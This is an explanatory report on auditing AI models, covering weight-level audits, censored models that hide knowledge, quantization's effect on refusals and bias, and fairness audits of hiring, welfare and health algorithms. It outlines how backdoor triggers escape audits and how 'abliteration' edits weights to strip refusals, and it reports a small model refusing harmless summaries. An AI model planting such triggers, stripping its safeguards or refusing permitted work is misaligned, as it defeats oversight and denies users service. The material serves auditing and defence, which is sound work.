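### What an auditor can learn from the weights

CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights but used them mainly to run the model under conditions it chose. It tested the model by sending prompts and checking what the model did, much as a black-box auditor would. Testers who work this way tend to find only the faults they think to look for. In late 2025, for example, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking went along with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. An auditor who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

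White-box methods can sometimes find a behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the internal activity of pairs of models. They fed the same text to both models and recorded the activity in the middle layers. They then trained a separate network, called a crosscoder, to break each recording down into "features", which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They reserved some features for each model alone to make differences between the two easier to see.

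Researchers used a crosscoder to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, without setting it to look for political features. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. To check what each feature did, they strengthened or weakened it while the model was answering. Changing the Qwen feature turned censorship on and off. Strengthening the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, but weakening it had no effect they could interpret.

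The method produces false alarms and misses some differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured both on artificial data in which they knew the right answers. Their crosscoder found more of the real differences than earlier designs did, but it generally produced more false alarms too. No list of right answers exists for real models, so an auditor can't tell how many differences the method has missed. The largest model in the study had 20 billion parameters, and GLM-5.2 has more than 35 times as many.

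Auditors can also use the weights to find out whether a model holds information that it has learned to conceal. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they must hold the information. The researchers selected 90 questions that tended to draw false answers, compiled over 1,500 facts to check the answers against, and then tried several methods of eliciting the truth.

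Three methods worked most reliably. The first was to give the model plain text to continue, without the formatting that marks a conversation. The second was to show it examples of truthful answers on other subjects. The third, which requires the weights or a fine-tuning service, was to fine-tune it on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. No method removed all the false answers.

To detect lies, Casademunt and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. The probes worked well, but asking the censored model whether its own answer was true worked about as well, though it took more computing. White-box access therefore did little to improve lie detection here. The facts used to check answers came from an American model, GPT-4.1-mini, so the study would not reveal falsehoods that it shares with the censored models.

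### Why an audit cannot rule out a hidden trigger

Censorship is fairly easy to find because the censored topics are well known, but a backdoor is much harder to find. Someone who controls a model's training could teach it to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase, date or situation, and then to do something harmful, such as inserting a security flaw into the code it writes. CAISI's audit of GLM-5.2 did not include a search for such triggers.

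Random testing is very unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. If a fault appears in one prompt in a million, an auditor needs about three million random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. A deliberate trigger can be far rarer. Six words drawn from a list of 2,000 can form 64 quintillion phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about two million years.

An auditor who has the weights can search systematically for prompts that produce a harmful answer, but must first guess what that answer is. The search may also fail if the model shows no sign of the behaviour until the prompt contains the whole trigger phrase.

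Comparing two models' internal activity has a related weakness. The crosscoders were trained on about 100 million pairs of recordings, made while the models processed web pages and chat transcripts. If none of that text contained the trigger, the pattern of activity it causes would probably not appear in the recordings, and the crosscoders could not learn it. Researchers have had more success comparing a model with a version of itself from before the harmful training, but the public may not have a clean earlier version of a model like GLM-5.2.

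Auditors can make backdoors riskier to plant, but they can't certify that a model has none. The same is true of closed models, although a developer could also let auditors search its training data and records for the examples that taught the model to respond to the trigger.

### Why a verdict does not carry over to other versions

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, only four weeks after CAISI's verdict on GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made the new model by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing its architecture. GLM-5.2 had failed every multi-stage attack in Irregular's tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)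 reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. It never completed the other ten, but further training alone had reduced the main limitation that the earlier audit found.

The safeguards may have changed too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, whereas published jailbreaks had achieved little against GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests. This difference doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 is easier to jailbreak, because the researchers used different techniques from CAISI's and work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Running the same test on both models would show whether the safeguards had weakened.

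Z.ai announces its new versions under new names, but other people can alter the weights and share the result without telling any auditor. In one common alteration, called "abliteration", someone runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the two and accompanies refusal, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. Light fine-tuning then repairs any damage. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests does not apply to a copy altered in this way, and CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

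Copies of a model with the same name can behave differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to DeepSeek-R1 and several other models, and measured how much each model's answers differed from those of a mostly Western comparison group. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly, but those from the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. The cause could be a change to the weights, a system prompt or a filter.

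Altering a model can also remove a fault. Casademunt and colleagues considered testing a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, but dropped it because it gave false answers about censored topics much less often than R1 did. They suspect this was because the underlying Llama was uncensored. An auditor therefore can't assume that a derived model has the faults or the safeguards of the model it came from.

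Audit findings about a model's capabilities are likely to survive modification better than findings about its refusals. Refusals can be removed without much loss of skill, so an audit of the original gives a rough idea of what an altered copy can do, though further training may make the copy more capable. Findings about refusals are the least durable because many people alter the model to remove refusals.

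An auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the files it tested. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. A hospital that downloads GLM-5.2 could then compute the hash of its own copy to confirm that it has the same weights as the auditor. If the codes differ, the hospital will have to run its own tests to find out whether the difference between the copies matters.

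## Auditing a model that runs on a user's own device or servers

When auditors test a hosted model, the company they are examining receives every prompt and can see what they are testing. With a local copy, they can work unobserved and repeat tests at very little cost. For example, Apple lets app developers use the language model on its devices free and offline (Apple, 2025), so an auditor with a suitable Mac can ask it the same question ten thousand times and pay only for electricity.

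Auditors can also test a local model on material that they could not send to an outside company. A clinic can try one on its own patients' notes, including their abbreviations and mistakes, without the notes leaving the building. Users get the same privacy, but only for work that the device does itself. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, passes some requests to larger models on servers. Apple says that these servers never store users' data or share it with anyone, including Apple. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, Apple also plans to let apps reach hosted models such as Claude and Gemini through the same developer framework as Apple's own models. An app built on that framework may therefore be sending text elsewhere. A simple check is to disconnect the device from the network and see which features still work.

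When a model runs locally, nobody holds a central record of what it did. A company that hosts a model can search its logs once someone notices a fault. Apple's on-device summaries of messages and emails, by contrast, are spread over hundreds of millions of devices, so an auditor who suspects a fault has no collection of past summaries to search.

### What fits on a device

Memory limits the size of the model a user can run. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 4 gigabytes, and those of a 70-billion-parameter model about 35. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of model servers left open to the internet, found models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on 26 per cent of the machines, and smaller models were nearly as common.

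Apple's 20-billion-parameter model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, needs a Mac, an iPhone Air or one of the iPhone 17 Pro models. It handles images, dictation and speech as well as text. The 3-billion-parameter model, AFM 3 Core, is a modest improvement on its predecessor. Apple's own graders preferred the new model's answers on 46 per cent of prompts and the 2025 model's on 23 per cent. Apple published no scores on public benchmarks at launch.

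The way Apple divides work between device and cloud is better evidence of the gap between these models and hosted ones. It sends complex reasoning and tasks that require tools to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. The Decoder reported that in 2025 Apple recommended its 3-billion-parameter model for summarising and extracting information rather than for open-ended chat. An organisation with its own servers can run much more capable models, such as GLM-5.2, which CAISI found equal to a closed model released about six months earlier. Apple's launch figures don't allow a similar estimate for its phones, but the gap is plainly much wider.

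### AI Forensics' audit of Apple's model

AI Forensics published its audit on 12 February 2026, four months before Apple announced the third generation. The auditors wrote an app that passed test texts to the on-device model through Apple's developer framework and collected the summaries.

The test for differences by ethnicity used 200 fictitious news stories, each written in four versions that differed only in the protagonist's stated ethnicity. The model summarised every version ten times, which gave 8,000 summaries. It mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity in 53 per cent of summaries when the person was White, 64 per cent when Black, 86 per cent when Hispanic and 89 per cent when Asian, according to The Decoder. Summaries of the same story tend to be similar, so 8,000 of them provide less information than 8,000 independent results would. Even if each story counts only once, the 11-point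 gap between White and Black protagonists has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is probably real. The 36-point gap between White and Asian protagonists is far too large to be due to chance.

The researchers also had the model summarise 200 real BBC headlines. It kept women's first names in 80 per cent of cases and men's in 69 per cent, and more often referred to men by surname alone.

The largest test used 70,000 short texts about two people with different jobs, in which a pronoun could refer to either. A faithful summary would leave the question open. In 77 per cent of cases, Apple's model tied the pronoun to one of the two people, and 67 per cent of these choices followed a gender stereotype, such as "she" for the nurse and "he" for the surgeon. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all the texts that ended in a stereotype:

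0.77 × 0.67 ≈ 0.52

About 52 per cent of the summaries introduced a stereotype, 25 per cent went against one, and 23 per cent left the pronoun open. If the model had chosen a pronoun just as often but at random, about 38 per cent would have matched a stereotype. The preference for stereotypes therefore adds about 13 points, and the rest comes from choosing a pronoun instead of leaving it open.

A further 900 ambiguous texts covered eight other characteristics, including religion, disability and age. In one, two clients had taken a test and one was positive; the summary gave the positive result to the gay client. Apple's model invented an association like this in 15 per cent of cases, and 72 per cent of these followed a stereotype. Google's Gemma3-1B, an open-weight model a third of the size, invented associations in 6 per cent of cases on the same texts, and 59 per cent of these followed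 a stereotype. Apple's model therefore invented stereotyped associations in about 11 per cent of all its summaries, compared with 3.5 per cent for Gemma, so small size alone can't explain Apple's result. But a model can avoid inventing associations by copying ambiguous sentences, and the published rates don't show whether Gemma's summaries were as useful as Apple's.

AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) gives the sample sizes for the job and social tests. Press reports put the total at more than 10,000 summaries, which must exclude most of the job texts. Neither The Decoder nor AppleInsider reports a reply from Apple.

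AI Forensics acknowledges that it designed its texts to expose bias, and that real messages may contain fewer ambiguous pronouns. The 52 per cent rate therefore applies only to ambiguous sentences about two people with different jobs, and the rate for everyday notifications is probably much lower. Even a low rate could affect many people, given how many devices run the model.

### Add-ons that outsiders cannot test

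Apple's framework gives developers the general base model, but not the adapter that Apple adds for its own summaries. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that prepares the model for one task. AI Forensics' figures therefore apply most directly to other companies' apps that use the base model. Apple's own lock-screen summaries on the iPhone could be better or worse.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, point out that this makes Apple's published results for the adapter impossible to check. They audited the base model from an ordinary laptop and compared it with three open-weight models of similar size. When they asked it 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that do not exist, it confidently made up an answer to 69 per cent of them, against 7 to 26 per cent for the other models. It also refused to summarise 18 per cent of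 310 harmless texts, while the others refused none. Switching on Apple's more permissive filter setting changed one of 304 results.

When the model did produce a summary, it was the most faithful of the four, with 86 per cent of its summaries supported by the source. Another language model assessed this, and no human checked its judgements. The other three models ran on a hosted service, which could account for part of the differences.

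Users would have trouble spotting the wrong answers. The model reported an average confidence of 98.8 out of 100, whether or not it was right. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 visible features of the model's answers, such as length and hedging. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the classifier identified the correct one 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

Asking the model each question five times worked better. The researchers withheld the answer when the replies disagreed too much. On 76 false-premise questions, this cut confidently invented answers from 75 to 3 per cent. On factual questions, accuracy rose from 43 to 83 per cent, but the system answered only 28 per cent of them. The method also needs about five times as much computing, which drains a phone's battery.

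Pandey and colleagues did not record which build of the model or version of the operating system they tested. Anyone who repeats the audit and gets a different result won't know whether Apple changed the model.

### Copies that differ between devices

Two iPhone users may now use the same feature and get answers from different models, because only some phones can run Core Advanced. The number of parameters Core Advanced uses also varies with the task. An auditor who tests only a new Mac learns little about the model on an older phone. Users who postpone an operating-system update also keep the old model and its faults.

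A downloaded open model stays the same until its user replaces the file. Google's Gemma 2 was the third most common model family in SentinelLABS's survey, although its successor had been available for most of the scanning period.

Compression can also make copies differ. In that survey, 72 per cent of the model formats were 4-bit. People who compress a model usually check that it is still capable, but seldom check whether it still refuses the same requests.

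Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 4-bit copies of three small chat models with the originals. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 3B complied 45 per cent of the time before compression and 35 per cent after it. The compressed copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it was not simply better at spotting harm. Qwen2.5-3B did worse after compression in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. By an automated judge's count, the rate of harmful continuations rose from 18 to 24 per cent. Human labels showed a larger but less certain rise. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

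To test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights. The average effect almost disappeared. Reversing the sign of the errors reversed the change in behaviour. The effect therefore depends on how a particular build rounds the weights, and neither its size nor its general accuracy predicts it. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, did not noticeably change Llama or Qwen2.5. This is mildly reassuring because SentinelLABS found the format on 48 per cent of machines, but Kaya tested too few models to show that the result holds in general.

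Compression can also affect bias. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave three models 12,148 questions about people of different ages, genders, races, religions or incomes. The text never contained enough information to answer, so the right choice was always "unknown". They asked each question five times and selected the questions where the original model never chose the stereotyped answer. The table shows the percentage of these questions where the compressed copy chose the stereotyped answer at least once.

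| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5 | 3.4 | 21.1 |

A routine quality check could miss this, because Mistral's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 3 per cent at 4 bits.

The table includes only changes for the worse. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, counted changes in both directions across 50 compressed versions of ten models. Up to 21 per cent of answers switched between biased and unbiased without any significant change in the overall bias score, because the switches cancelled out. But bias worsened by up to 18.6 per cent for some groups and fell by up to 14.1 per cent for others. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found more stereotyping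 and unfairness after compression, but less toxic language.

The direction of the change at 4 bits is therefore hard to predict. The evidence of harm is stronger at 3 bits, where stereotyped answers rose from 17.5 to 24.2 per cent of the total, averaged over Rath and Maliakkal's three models. Auditors should compare a compressed copy with its original question by question and group by group, because similar overall scores can hide large changes.

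Auditors cannot make this comparison for Apple's models because Apple has not released an uncompressed version. Apple (2025) compressed its previous on-device model to 2 bits per weight, but simulated the rounding during training so that the model could adapt to it. The studies above concern rounding after training, so their figures may not apply to Apple's model.

### Servers left open to the internet

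Many people run open models with Ollama, a free program that normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 machines exposed this way in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30 per cent were in China.

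The machines were not all online at once. The scans detected 36 per cent of them only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The figure also excludes every server whose owner configured it properly, so it doesn't measure how many people run models locally.

An open server loses the privacy that running a model locally is meant to provide. Strangers can use the machine at the owner's expense, and if the model can search the owner's files, they can ask it for passwords. SentinelLABS found that about 48 per cent of the machines advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or contacting other software. At least 201 used a standard prompt that removes safety restrictions. SentinelLABS measured how many servers were open to abuse, but did not count how many strangers had used them. It could not identify the type of network for almost a fifth of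 the machines, which makes it hard to warn their owners.

### Failures that nobody reports

The best-known failures of Apple's on-device model came to light because they embarrassed large news organisations. In December 2024 an alert summarising BBC News stories falsely said that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murder, had shot himself. Another falsely told New York Times readers that Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested. The BBC complained repeatedly. Apple disabled the summaries for news apps on 16 January 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Apple Intelligence* page, but summaries of personal messages continued.

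A mistake in the summary of a private message is much less likely to be discovered, because the sender doesn't see the summary and the recipient may never compare it with the original. Users can report problems with the feature, according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025), but only the ones they notice. The number of reported incidents is therefore a poor guide to how often an on-device model fails.

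### How an organisation can restore the record

An organisation that runs its own model can keep the log that a hosting company would otherwise keep. A shared server can record each request and answer, any tools the model used, and whether someone corrected the result. If the model runs on separate laptops, each laptop has to send its records to a central store. The log may contain the patient notes or contracts that the organisation wanted to keep private, so it should stay on the premises, with few people able to read it and a fixed date for deletion. A clinic might keep the full text only for a random sample and for cases that staff have flagged, and record just the time, user and model version for the rest.

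Each entry also needs to identify the system that produced it. For an open model, this means recording a cryptographic hash of the weights and any adapter, along with the system prompt, the settings and the version of the software that runs the model. For Apple's model, an organisation can record the device type and the operating-system build.

It can also run a fixed set of prompts with random variation switched off and compare the replies over time. When Kaya ran the same weights twice on 100 prompts, two models reproduced every reply exactly. Replies from 8-bit copies matched the originals word for word only 7 to 35 per cent of the time, though the copies refused about as often. A changed reply is therefore a sensitive sign that something in the system has changed, but weak evidence of whether the change matters.

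To find out, the organisation can run the old and new versions on the same test prompts. Suppose that out of n prompts, the old version alone fails on b and the new version alone on c. The failure rate has changed by (c − b)/n, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Kaya's jailbreak test of Llama used 400 prompts. Only the original model complied with 54 of them, and only the compressed copy complied with another 13, so compliance fell by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of 4 points. With 100 prompts and the same proportions, the margin would be 8 points, and a clinic could barely detect a 10-point drop. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts, which is practical when the model runs on the clinic's own hardware.

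The organisation should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, an adapter, the prompt or the software, and after every operating-system update. A monthly run would also catch changes that nobody announced. Staff reports can supply new test cases. If a nurse finds that a summary has attributed one patient's result to another, the clinic can look up which version produced it, rerun the same note through that version, and add the note to the next test.

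## Testing a specialised system for bias

Auditors often have better evidence when a system has only one task. For example, an auditor of a hospital tool that predicts overnight deterioration knows who uses it and can count how many sick patients it missed, separately for men and women or for Black and White patients. By contrast, AI Forensics had to write its own ambiguous sentences to test Apple's summaries, because there is no record of correct summaries of private messages.

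A narrow task makes unfairness easier to measure but does not stop a system from learning the prejudice in past decisions. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) notes that a tool Amazon built to rank job applicants learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". With other systems, the developer cannot measure what matters, so it trains the system to predict a proxy that is easier to record, such as arrests instead of crimes.

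Some groups may also be nearly absent from the data. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) drew its test cases from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The collection had only five usable cases of pneumonia in men aged 80 or over, so Kale and Bajwa dropped pneumonia from the test. A model that found all five could still miss up to 45 per cent of such cases, by the same calculation that gave a 26 per cent bound for ten exploit tasks without a refusal.

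A system can still be biased after race and sex are deleted from its data, because postcodes, job histories and medical bills carry some of the same information. None of the health-care, welfare and hiring systems described below received a person's race as an input, but most still treated groups differently.

### Planning the audit

An audit of a specialised system can proceed in six steps.

1. Define the decision and the harm. A deterioration warning brings a nurse to the bedside, so the main harm is a missed patient. A fraud warning brings an investigator, so the main harm is to innocent people who come under suspicion.
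2. Check whether the target measures what matters. The vendor has to disclose which outcome the system learned to predict. "Transferred to intensive care", for example, depends partly on how many beds were free.
3. Obtain predictions and outcomes by group, including for people the system did not flag. A hospital learns what happened to all its patients. A welfare office would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged applications, and an employer never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have worked.
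4. Compare the error rates between groups, with a margin of error for each. A gap in a small group may be due to chance, and a small group can also hide a real gap.
5. Repeat the test on local data. A tool that performed well on the vendor's patients may do worse at a hospital whose patients are older or whose staff keep records differently.
6. Repeat it after deployment, because the people being scored change and staff change how they work in response to the tool.

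### Error rates that cannot all be equal

The fourth step is harder than it looks, because there are several error rates to compare. Suppose a system flags people who it predicts will have some outcome, such as committing another crime. Three measures describe its mistakes:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom it fails to flag.
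- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that if an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a system usually cannot have the same false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) in both groups, even though it seems reasonable to ask for all three.

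Take a group of N people and let p be its base rate, the fraction who have the outcome. The system correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If a system has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) in two groups, but the outcome is more common in one of them, its false positive rate (FPR) must differ too. For example, suppose each group has 1,000 people, and PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in both. If half of the first group has the outcome, the system flags 350 of the 500 people with it and about 233 of the 500 without it, so FPR is about 47 per cent. If 30 per cent of the second group has the outcome, the system flags 210 of the 300 people with it and 140 of the 700 without it,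 so FPR is 20 per cent. People without the outcome are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though a flag is equally reliable in both.

The developer could instead hold the false positive rate at 20 per cent and the false negative rate at 30 per cent in both groups. A flag would then be correct 78 per cent of the time in the first group and 60 per cent in the second. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the system never flags anyone wrongly, but an auditor can rarely assume either.

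This arithmetic explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended within two years. If PPV and the share of reoffenders missed were the same for both groups, those base rates would make the FPR for Black defendants about 1.6 times as high. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

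The identity takes the base rates as given, but they come from records. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate of reoffending will be too high, and a rating that looks equally reliable across groups in those records may not be.

An auditor therefore has to choose which equality matters most, and the harm defined in the first step is the best guide. If a flag leads to a harsher sentence or an investigation, FPR matters most, because it measures how often innocent people are flagged. If a flag brings help, the people harmed are those the system misses, so FNR matters more. PPV matters to a judge or doctor who needs to know how much to trust a flag. Publishing all three, with the base rates, lets people who would have chosen differently check the result.

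### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

Comparing error rates does not help if the system predicts the wrong outcome. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Such tools scored roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent automatically qualified for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients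 above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the last patients chosen from each group were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, and the health system treated that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked the scores only against cost would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

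To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent when it predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

Human review did little to correct the scores. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, and 19.2 per cent of those who joined were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3 per cent, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 per cent.

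The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the data and training method but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. This test shows that a better target can remove most of a bias without any special fairness technique, though it does not prove that hospitals went on to use the new version.

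Outsiders rarely get the access that made this study possible. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs and scores, knew its target, and could link the scores to laboratory results and diagnoses. An auditor with access only to the algorithm's internal workings could have found that it predicted cost, but would have needed the medical records to find out how this affected Black patients.

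### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid this kind of failure. It spent hundreds of thousands of euros on Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications that deserved investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city hired consultants, tested repeatedly for bias and sought feedback from a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, and they published their findings in 2025.

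The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, none of which referred directly to gender or ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city had trained the model on past investigations, and it admitted that caseworkers' labels were open to subjective interpretation. The training data was also unrepresentative of the real population, because more than half of its cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 per cent of recipients.

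Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives percentage results for the first version of the model on four measures of fairness.

| Measure | What it counts | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged applicants, out of the whole group | 53.0 | 34.6 |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of the whole group | 17.7 | 13.7 |
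| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 43.9 | 25.9 |
| False discovery rate (1 − PPV) | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of those flagged | 33.3 | 39.6 |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, where flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The figures imply base rates of about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch ones, so by Chouldechova's identity the model could not treat both groups equally on every measure at once. Those base rates depend on investigators' judgements, which may also have been biased.

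The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones. Caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to have wrongly investigated non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones, so the model had not simply copied their mistakes.

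The city tried to correct the model by changing how much each training example counted. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to other applicants. It did the opposite for cases not worth investigating. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal, but the gap between their false discovery rates grew. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew.

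From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model was meant to produce fewer investigations with a higher success rate, but investigations mostly increased and the success rate barely changed. In November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the pilot, and in autumn 2024 it abandoned the project.

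Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal. The threshold was probably too low for a population with so few suspect applications, which would explain the extra investigations but not the change in who was harmed by them. Some of the shift may also be due to chance, since the pilot lasted only three months. The model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. Leaving a random sample of applications to caseworkers would have preserved the comparison.

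Data protection law stopped Amsterdam from handing over individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. Other public bodies could use this arrangement, though it requires trust in the body under examination. It also exposed a weakness in the city's record-keeping, since staff could not reproduce the original split between training and test data or exactly match their published results.

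### Specialised and general models on the same test

Amsterdam's model failed, but an organisation that rejects a specialised system may use a general language model instead, which could be worse. Several studies have directly compared specialised systems with general language models, with mixed results.

The strongest result for a specialised system comes from hiring. Anzenberg and colleagues removed names and other personal details from CVs, then gave about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs to nine general models and to Match Score, a model trained specifically on hiring data. They calculated an impact ratio, which is the selection rate of the least-selected group divided by that of the most-selected group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and US regulators' "four-fifths rule" treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign.

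Match Score's impact ratio for race was 0.957, compared with 0.809 for DeepSeek R1, the best general model, and 0.774 for GPT-4o. The gap between Match Score and DeepSeek R1 is too large to be explained by the margins of error. For groups defined by both race and gender, Match Score's ratio was 0.906, and no general model scored above 0.773. GPT-4o did better on gender alone, at 0.997 against Match Score's 0.933. Match Score was also more accurate. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, it would rank the successful one higher about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the best general models.

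Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, which makes Match Score, so an independent repeat of the study would be valuable. The general models received a prompt but no training on hiring data. "Successful" candidates were those who reached an on-site interview, an offer or a job, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with past employers. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings before deciding, those figures favour it further. The impact ratio ignores outcomes, so it avoids this problem but cannot show whether equally able candidates had equal chances.

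Medical studies more often test for bias by changing one detail of a case. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) did this with 352 children's emergency visits. Each model rated a case's urgency on a five-level scale, then rated it again with one added detail about the patient, such as race or need for an interpreter. The researchers instructed the models to ignore these details. The table shows how often the rating changed when the added detail was about race or language, for seven of the nine models compared.

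| Model | Type | Rating changed (%) | Changed by more than one level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Trained for this triage task | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | Medical | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| MedGemma-4B-IT | Medical | 12.6 | 0.0 |
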